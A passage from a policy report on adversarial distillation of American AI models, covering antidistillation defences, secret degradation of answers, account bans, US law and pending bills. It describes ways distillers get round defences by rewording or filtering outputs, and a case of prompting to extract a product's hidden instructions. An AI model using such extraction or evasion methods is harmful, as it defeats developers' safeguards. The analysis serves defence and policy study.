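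*Antidistillation Sampling* reports that the altered reasoning was much less effective for training while the teacher remained useful. However, the later *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) reports that methods that greatly reduce what students learn often make the teacher's answers notably less accurate.

One solution is to let the teacher finish and then rewrite its reasoning. *Answer-then-Edit* complicates the presentation so that the student has trouble finding the main line of reasoning. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) also rewrites the reasoning without changing the teacher's accuracy. It reports that the method worked against students with up to 32 billion parameters.

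*Trace Rewriting* found that stronger students lost more, perhaps because they learned the corrupted patterns better. This is encouraging for developers, since the accused laboratories have strong students. But the trend may not extend to a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost 90 times as many as a 32-billion-parameter student.

A distiller can also check the data before training the student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman, 2026) found that earlier defences often left broken syntax and repetition, so a distiller could spot the altered replies and discard them or ask for new ones. The paper's method treats the problem as a contest between developer and distiller and limits how noticeable the changes may be. It consistently hindered students while preserving the teacher's performance, but it was tested only on students with about 1 to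 3 billion parameters.

*Antidistillation is Cheap* tested whether a distiller could clean up the altered text by rewording it. The paper changed the style of a teacher model's reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, then ran the results through DIPPER, a program that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs. Student models trained on the reworded text still did badly. But DIPPER dates from 2023, and a laboratory would more likely reword the text with a modern language model, which the paper treats as a stronger attack.

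*The Distillation Game* (2026) argues that researchers usually test a defence on a student model that trains equally on every reply it receives. A real distiller can remove the worst replies or give more weight to the best ones, so these tests may make a defence look better than it is. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) argues that a defence can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another, so a claim that it works means little unless the researchers say which kind of attacker they tested it against.

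A more basic problem with applying this research to Claude or GPT is that most of these methods alter reasoning that users can see, and American developers already hide much of it. To affect a distiller who collects final answers, a developer would have to alter the answers that ordinary customers pay for. It can add clutter to an explanation of a physics problem, but it has much less freedom to alter a computer program that has to pass tests.

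Rewording the answer is safer for users but may not do much to hinder a student model. *DistillGuard* (2026) compares several defences, including one in which a second model paraphrases the teacher's answers at three strengths. This is meant to stop the student from learning the teacher's exact habits of expression. A laboratory that wants Claude's coding ability may not care about those habits, and might even prefer training data that doesn't make its model sound like Claude.

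### Worse answers without notice

In the September advisory, US security agencies suggest that developers alter answers without telling the account holder. SecureWorld reports that the suggested changes are shallower reasoning, alternative but correct ways to solve a problem, and changes in style. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies intend this for requests that a developer is highly confident are malicious.

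The NSA, CISA and FBI argue for keeping the downgrade secret because a distiller who knew about it could switch to another account or pathway. That is true, but they also say that the Chinese companies use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", so these companies may notice the downgrade without being told.

A laboratory can test a suspected account with only 400 exchanges by sending the same 200 questions through it and through an account it trusts. If 180 of the trusted account's answers are correct and 160 of the suspected account's are, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

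A different but correct solution would pass this test, but it would still teach the student a correct method, so the developer would gain little. To hurt the student, the change has to make the data worse in a way the laboratory doesn't measure. This may be possible for long explanations, where quality is hard to score, but the opportunity is narrower than the advisory suggests.

An innocent customer is less likely to run such a test. Paganini describes the proposal as actively deceiving suspected distillers about the quality of what they receive, and a wrongly flagged hospital would be deceived too. The loss of quality could be serious, as it was when the resellers' version of Gemini answered medical questions, though a developer would presumably make a smaller change.

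The number of innocent customers affected depends on the evidence the developer requires. In the earlier million-account example, requiring both a detector's flag and a link to other suspicious accounts spared almost all innocent customers. This is a strong reason to follow the agencies' advice about high confidence.

Even a correct flag can harm the wrong people if the developer applies it to a whole account. In the earlier example of a mixed pool, only one request in 20 was for distillation, so altering every answer would mostly punish programmers who were using a transfer station to fix their code. They have broken the rules on access, but they aren't distilling anything. Altering only the answers to distillation requests would be fairer, but the developer would have to identify those requests.

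The agencies make an exception for AI safety researchers and outside evaluators, who they think should be told about altered answers. This partly answers the objection that silent changes would corrupt research. A team that unknowingly measured a degraded Claude could publish the wrong result, and evaluators are easy to mistake for distillers, as Khilar's simulation showed.

But the developer first has to know who the researchers are. Some evaluators use ordinary accounts because they want to measure the product the public receives. Others are students without a recognised institution. A list of exempt researchers would also attract impostors, as Anthropic's security research programmes already have.

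A refusal is easier for an innocent customer to deal with than an altered answer, because the customer knows about it and can appeal. Developers could also tell customers later which answers they had altered. If they did so after 30 days, a bank could repeat the affected work and ask for a refund. A laboratory would also learn which answers to throw out, but it might already have spent weeks training on them.

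Secrecy also affects customers who haven't been flagged. SecureWorld notes that the agencies have published the idea, so heavy users may now wonder whether a disappointing answer was deliberately downgraded. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Customers can't easily verify this if the changes are secret.

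### When a check raises the price of access

Qian found that stricter checks created new businesses that helped people pass them. Her finding is a good reason not to expect any check to end the trade, but checks do make it more expensive, since people pay for a stranger's face scan to pass them. CNAS found a relay platform that lists a "ban cost" beside its ordinary expenses, so bans cost at least one operator enough to budget for them.

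How much a check adds to the cost depends on how long each account lasts. The number of accounts a distiller needs is

accounts = tokens wanted / (tokens per account per day × days before a ban),

and multiplying that by the price of an account gives the cost of getting in, before paying for any tokens.

Suppose a laboratory wants 6.4 billion tokens, takes a million a day from each account, and pays someone $30 to pass each identity check. The $30 is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable price for Claude accounts.

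| Time before a ban | Accounts needed | Cost of identity checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 640 | $19,200 |
| 1 day | 6,400 | $192,000 |
| 2 hours | 76,800 | About $2.3 million |

An identity check that adds almost nothing to the cost of a long-lived account can therefore become expensive when accounts are banned quickly. But even $2.3 million may not deter a large laboratory, given that a leading model's training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to CNAS.

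A transfer station can absorb much less added cost, because it sells a dollar's worth of tokens for about 14 cents. If it funds an account with a stolen card, a $30 identity check still adds 6 cents per dollar of tokens when the account supplies $500 worth. If the developer bans the account after $100 worth, the check adds 30 cents per dollar, and the station loses money on every sale.

Higher costs would therefore drive away hobbyists and freelance programmers before they stopped a laboratory. This could still make the laboratory easier to detect, because there would be less ordinary traffic to hide its requests.

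Researchers could test whether a check had raised costs by comparing station prices before and after a developer introduced it, and doing the same for another developer's models. If the price of Claude rose from 14 to 21 cents per dollar while GPT rose from 14 to 15, the check might account for about 6 cents of the increase. Researchers would have to allow for changes in official prices and the release of a popular new model. A developer could also measure how long accounts survived before a ban, which outsiders can't see. The number of bans alone is poor evidence, because it also rises when suppliers register more accounts.

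The researchers would also need to test the models. A station whose costs have risen may keep its price and send more requests to a cheaper model. Its customers would then get the model they ordered less often, and a price survey would miss the change.

Evidence on prices is thin so far. The later ZDNet Korea column, which drew on The Information's October reporting, gave a discount within the range Qian had reported in May. This suggests that developers' checks hadn't made access much more expensive by the autumn. But the two accounts used different sources, and neither included a test of which models customers received.

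A company that uses a relay platform because it can't buy Claude directly may save money but expose its source code, the kind of leak that China's Ministry of State Security warned about in June.

A laboratory may have to distill from a weaker model. Zhipu's employees gave up on Claude Fable, the model they had wanted to copy, and kept distilling without it.

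## Law, enforcement and sharing of information

A developer can close an account on its own, but it needs a court or a government to make the people behind the account pay damages or give up their servers. US law offers strong claims against people who steal access to a model, but the claims against people who pay for access are weaker, and most are untested.

### Whom the terms of use bind

Terms of use are a contract, so they bind whoever accepted them. If a laboratory registers an account through a shell company, Anthropic can try to show that the shell acted for the laboratory and sue both. If the laboratory buys from a transfer station, Anthropic's contract is with the station or with whoever lent their name to the account, and the laboratory may never have agreed to anything. Anthropic could still accuse the laboratory of inducing the station to break a contract, which US states generally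 treat as a separate wrong. It would then have to prove that the laboratory knew about the terms.

It's also hard to prove a loss when the distiller paid. Courts usually award what the breach cost the victim, and a distiller who spent $9,600 on API tokens has paid Anthropic's price for them. Anthropic's complaint is that it may later lose customers to the copied model, and to put a figure on that, it would have to show how much its data improved the model. The loss is clearer when subscriptions are shared. In the earlier example, eight plans supplied the same tokens for $1,600, so Anthropic could at least claim the $8,000 difference.

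Some US courts also refuse to enforce terms that mainly forbid copying, because they think Congress left copying to copyright law. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a web-scraping company, partly for this reason. A ban on training a competing model might still be enforceable, because it restricts how customers use answers as well as whether they copy them.

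### Hacking, fraud, trade secrets and copyright

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, punishes people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the second part narrowly. A police officer had looked up a number plate for money, against his department's rules, but the Court held that he hadn't broken this law because he was entitled to open those records. A customer who pays for Claude under a real name and trains a model on the answers is in a similar position.

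Anthropic has a better argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act once it has denied someone access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke that law by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop. A laboratory that keeps opening accounts after being banned looks more like Power Ventures than like the police officer in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), who was allowed to use the database he misused. Stolen keys are the easiest case, because the thief never had permission from anyone.

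Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which covers lies told electronically to obtain money or property. Paying for access doesn't necessarily defeat this charge. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of a contractor who had lied to win public painting jobs, even though he did the painting. A prosecutor in a distillation case would still have to show that the customer's false name mattered to the developer and that a model's answers count as property.

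Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner keeps secret. A model's weights qualify, but a distiller never receives them. The model's answers are a poor candidate for protection because the developer sells them to anyone who accepts its terms. US law also expressly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. Hidden reasoning is a better candidate, especially if a laboratory lied about its identity and used deceptive prompts to extract it. The law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret.

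Copyright helps model providers least. US law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025, so text that Claude writes by itself generally has no copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI also assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer.

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* arose after Thomson Reuters refused to license its Westlaw database to Ross, which wanted to build a competing legal search engine. Ross got training material through another company that had access. In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected Ross's claim that this was fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed copying, and Ross appealed. Ross's way of getting the material resembles distillation through a reseller, but Thomson Reuters had a copyright to enforce because people had written the Westlaw summaries.

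| Actor | Most promising claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with its own false accounts | Breach of contract or wire fraud, and hacking law after a ban | Its staff and most of its assets are in China |
| Laboratory that buys from a station | Inducing the station to break its contract | It has no contract with the developer |
| Station operator | Breach of contract or fraud, and hacking law for stolen accounts | The operator is hard to identify and easy to replace |
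| Buyer of old transcripts | Trade secrets, if they contain hidden reasoning | The buyer sent the developer no requests |
| Thief who takes a customer's key | Hacking law | Somebody has to find the thief |

As of early December 2026, no American developer appears to have sued a laboratory for distilling its models, and no prosecution for distillation is publicly known. The Global Times article by Chen and Zhang reported Tian Feng's complaint that Anthropic was using litigation to protect a monopoly, but it didn't name a case. Anthropic had complained about Alibaba in a letter to senators.

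The closest lawsuits concern conduct other than collecting training data from a model. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139 is based on the use of stolen API keys. In February 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway used false medical credentials and then asked questions designed to reveal the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's product. The alleged conduct is extraction by prompting, but the target was instructions rather than training data.

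Developers have a practical reason to avoid court. If Anthropic sued a laboratory, for example, it would have to explain how it linked thousands of accounts to that laboratory, and the laboratory's lawyers would be entitled to examine the evidence.

### The White House memorandum

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memorandum on adversarial distillation, NSTM-4, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who signed it, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

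Kratsios also conceded that foreign actors can't replicate the full capabilities of the American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International explains that he was concerned they could release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This is a more modest claim than saying a model was stolen. A developer's losses would also be harder to prove, because a customer who needs the full capabilities would still have to buy the original.

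He added that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" and remove mechanisms that keep a model ideologically neutral. Distillation can also remove safeguards by accident.

The memorandum commits the administration to four things:

- telling American AI companies about distillation attempts, including the tactics and the actors involved
- helping those companies coordinate their defences
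- developing best practices with them for finding and stopping campaigns
- exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable

These commitments place no requirements on developers or cloud companies and no penalties on distillers. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the measures reasonable but compared them to the ineffective steps Washington took during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He thought the worst omission was chip export controls, which he considered the government's most effective tool. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* similarly recommends specific accountability mechanisms and a policy that connects distillation to chip access.

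The State Department then told American diplomats, in a cable, to raise the issue with their host governments. It also sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

### The bills on model extraction

Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorization to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing an access control, using false or unauthorized credentials, or breaking terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from how many queries were sent, whether they focused on one skill, whether accounts were coordinated, or whether the timing matched another model's development. Paying for access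 would not be a defence, so the bill would fill the largest gap in existing law.

The version introduced in April applies only to foreigners, so it wouldn't cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models. But any foreigner who carries out an attack becomes an "entity of concern", including a start-up in Lyon that trains a small model on a few hundred of Claude's answers. The definition also depends on querying, so SenseTime, which bought transcripts of other people's exchanges, could argue that it hadn't queried any model.

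The same bill covers resellers, which it calls "fraudulent account network providers" and defines as foreign entities that knowingly give entities of concern access to accounts that a developer's location rules would deny them. Any foreign person in China is an entity of concern, so a transfer station would qualify even if all its customers were students, and officials wouldn't have to trace any requests to a laboratory. The bill exempts services that only help people in countries like China reach the internet for free expression, which probably protects ordinary VPNs.

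Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine who had carried out attacks or supplied accounts. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a committee of officials would then vote on adding the companies identified to the Entity List, which restricts what anyone may export to them. The president could also freeze their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), but wouldn't have to. Just Security favours this discretion because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory stopped.

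The bill also requires a public list of attackers and a report to Congress on how much distillation contributed to each laboratory's models. The report may be the most useful part of the bill, even if nobody is sanctioned, because the September advisory called distillation central to the companies' strategy without measuring its contribution.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

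The Senate has its own bill, the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act, which Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues introduced on 5 August. Senator Andy Kim's *Senators Kim and Hagerty Lead Colleagues in Introducing Bill* (2026) says the bill would also have the government name the foreign entities responsible, work with industry on detection, and authorize export controls and financial sanctions.

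Neither bill had become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers had circulated BLADE language for the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed cleared three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment for inclusion in that bill. The article doesn't mention BLADE, so it was uncertain whether the final bill would include it. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapses, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

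### Remote computing and customer identification

A laboratory that can't buy the best chips for training on Claude's answers can rent them in a data centre abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for such rentals. The House passed it early in 2026, and in February Americans for Responsible Innovation was still asking the Senate to act, in its *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three measures cleared in December, also includes limits on remote access.

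Commerce has already issued a rule, which took effect on 19 November. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains that exporters now need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Operators sometimes also need a licence before they use chips already on site to supply such a company.

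These measures would make distillation less useful without making it harder to collect the data. The example in MyChesCo's *Senators Target Cloud Loophole as AI and Chip Security Risks Mount* is a Chinese firm renting clusters of chips. Sending prompts to Claude also uses advanced chips remotely, but a laboratory that buys answers by the token isn't an obvious target.

Customer identification rules would affect account pools more directly. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their names, addresses, payment sources and IP addresses. The proposal was still pending in 2025.

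Even if Commerce adopted the proposal unchanged, it might not cover a model developer's own API. The proposal covers services on which customers can run software they choose. An ordinary AWS account qualifies, so AWS would know more about some of the people using Claude on Bedrock. Customers of Anthropic's API only send prompts to a model that Anthropic runs, and an aggregator's customers do much the same. A distiller could therefore avoid the check by switching from AWS to either one.

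### Chinese rules on the same trade

China could close many transfer stations under its own law. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services that are offered to the public and can influence opinion to register and undergo a security assessment. Small stations ignore both requirements. The internet regulator can have a foreign service blocked if that service reaches the Chinese public without complying. A station that sells Claude in Beijing would struggle to comply, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there and has no reason to seek approval.

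The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A laboratory that queries Claude only to train its own models may therefore break Anthropic's terms without breaking these rules. Other Chinese laws restrict sending personal information abroad and selling identity data, which could affect relay stations and account merchants. China's security ministry has warned that relays endanger Chinese data, so any crackdown might aim to protect customers' source code without helping Anthropic.

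### What companies may tell each other

Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and courts judge most information sharing by weighing its benefits against its harm to competition.

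According to Just Security, sharing limited information about attacks would probably pass that test, but company lawyers would have to assess each case. Sharing a list of relay addresses carries little risk. Jointly deciding to ban a customer is riskier, because competitors who agree to refuse a customer can look like a cartel. Companies can reduce the risk by exchanging evidence and deciding separately whether to ban an account.

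The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance similar to their 2014 statement that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Congress put that position into law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Just Security suggests that Congress add protection for AI security when it renews that law or in H.R. 8283.

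Antitrust guidance wouldn't settle which companies share information. H.R. 8283 would create a voluntary, confidential channel for model owners to report to the government. The channel could leave out AWS and OpenRouter, which don't own Claude but know who their customers are, which is evidence the model owner lacks. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but an aggregator wouldn't naturally fit in a group for developers of frontier models.

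The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced on 22 October, would involve a wider range of companies. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* says the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with companies that offer or sell AI systems and companies that supply substantial computing infrastructure. Together they would define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting them. The work could include cloud providers and aggregators, but the standards would not themselves give companies a system for exchanging account details during a campaign.

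### Acting against the resellers

Feldman, Dagher and Xiao argue in their Lawfare investigation that the US government already has the tools to act against resellers, whose trade they call illegal. Resellers are an attractive target because one network can supply several laboratories at once.

Some stations commit crimes by paying with stolen cards or using forged identity documents. Others may only be breaking a contract, for example by splitting a properly paid subscription among programmers. Prosecutors would do best to start with the stolen cards and keys, because those cases don't need a new legal theory.

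A phased plan in Just Security starts with the laboratories. Commerce would put them on the Entity List, and the president would then issue a sanctions order under IEEPA. The later Just Security article leaves proxy operators for follow-on measures. This sequence makes sense because a laboratory has an established name, investors and a need for chips, while a small proxy station can reopen under another name the day after it is sanctioned.

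Sanctions could still hurt resellers through their suppliers, since some relays run on American servers and stations advertise on GitHub. Court-ordered seizures could also work. Uren describes how US authorities disrupted Raptor Train, a Chinese network of hijacked home devices that had more than 60,000 devices at its peak. Spies rather than distillers used it, but its operators, like a transfer station's, had to keep replacing the machines they lost. Uren wants a "constant drumbeat" of such takedowns. A single seizure would probably disrupt a station for only a day, but weekly seizures might raise its costs significantly.

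### Objections to wider restrictions

A broader approach would require a licence for any use of the strongest hosted models by foreigners. The Commerce Department order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June came close to this. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that the order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality at scale. A rule like this depends on knowing who the user is, so it will first affect customers who answer honestly.

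The legal basis for such orders is also doubtful. According to Lawfare, Commerce can impose a licence requirement immediately, without public comment, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. But export law regulates the release of existing technology, and a model's future answers don't exist yet, so Harvard Law Review calls the rules a "strained fit". It adds that in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the control list.

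Narrower sanctions would also burden ordinary companies. Cloud providers and aggregators would have to screen customers for links to listed laboratories. Just Security warns that if the president froze the laboratories' property, American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models would have to determine whether they could continue. An American programmer who uses one of Alibaba's free Qwen models might have to replace it because of how Alibaba used Claude.

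Sanctions also can't take back what a laboratory has already learned. Just Security cites research by Taiwan's Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology, which argues that other Chinese laboratories adopt extracted abilities through published techniques and open-weight models. Blocking Moonshot wouldn't stop a competitor from downloading one of its Kimi models and training on the model's answers.

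Critics also accuse the developers of hypocrisy. Computer Weekly notes that the companies complaining about distillation are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, says Washington can't call it fair use for American laboratories to train on the world's writing while calling it a "malicious attack" for Chinese laboratories to train on the outputs of American models.

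The developers can again answer that they object to false identities and stolen access, and a ruling in a case against Anthropic supports separating how material is obtained from how it is used. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a library from pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. By the same reasoning, a court could accept Alibaba's training on Claude's answers and still object to the fraudulent accounts it used to get them.

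That answer doesn't help against a distiller who registers honestly, pays the full price and breaks only the ban on training. Many websites also forbid companies from collecting their text for AI training, and a developer that ignored those terms would find it awkward to insist on its own terms.
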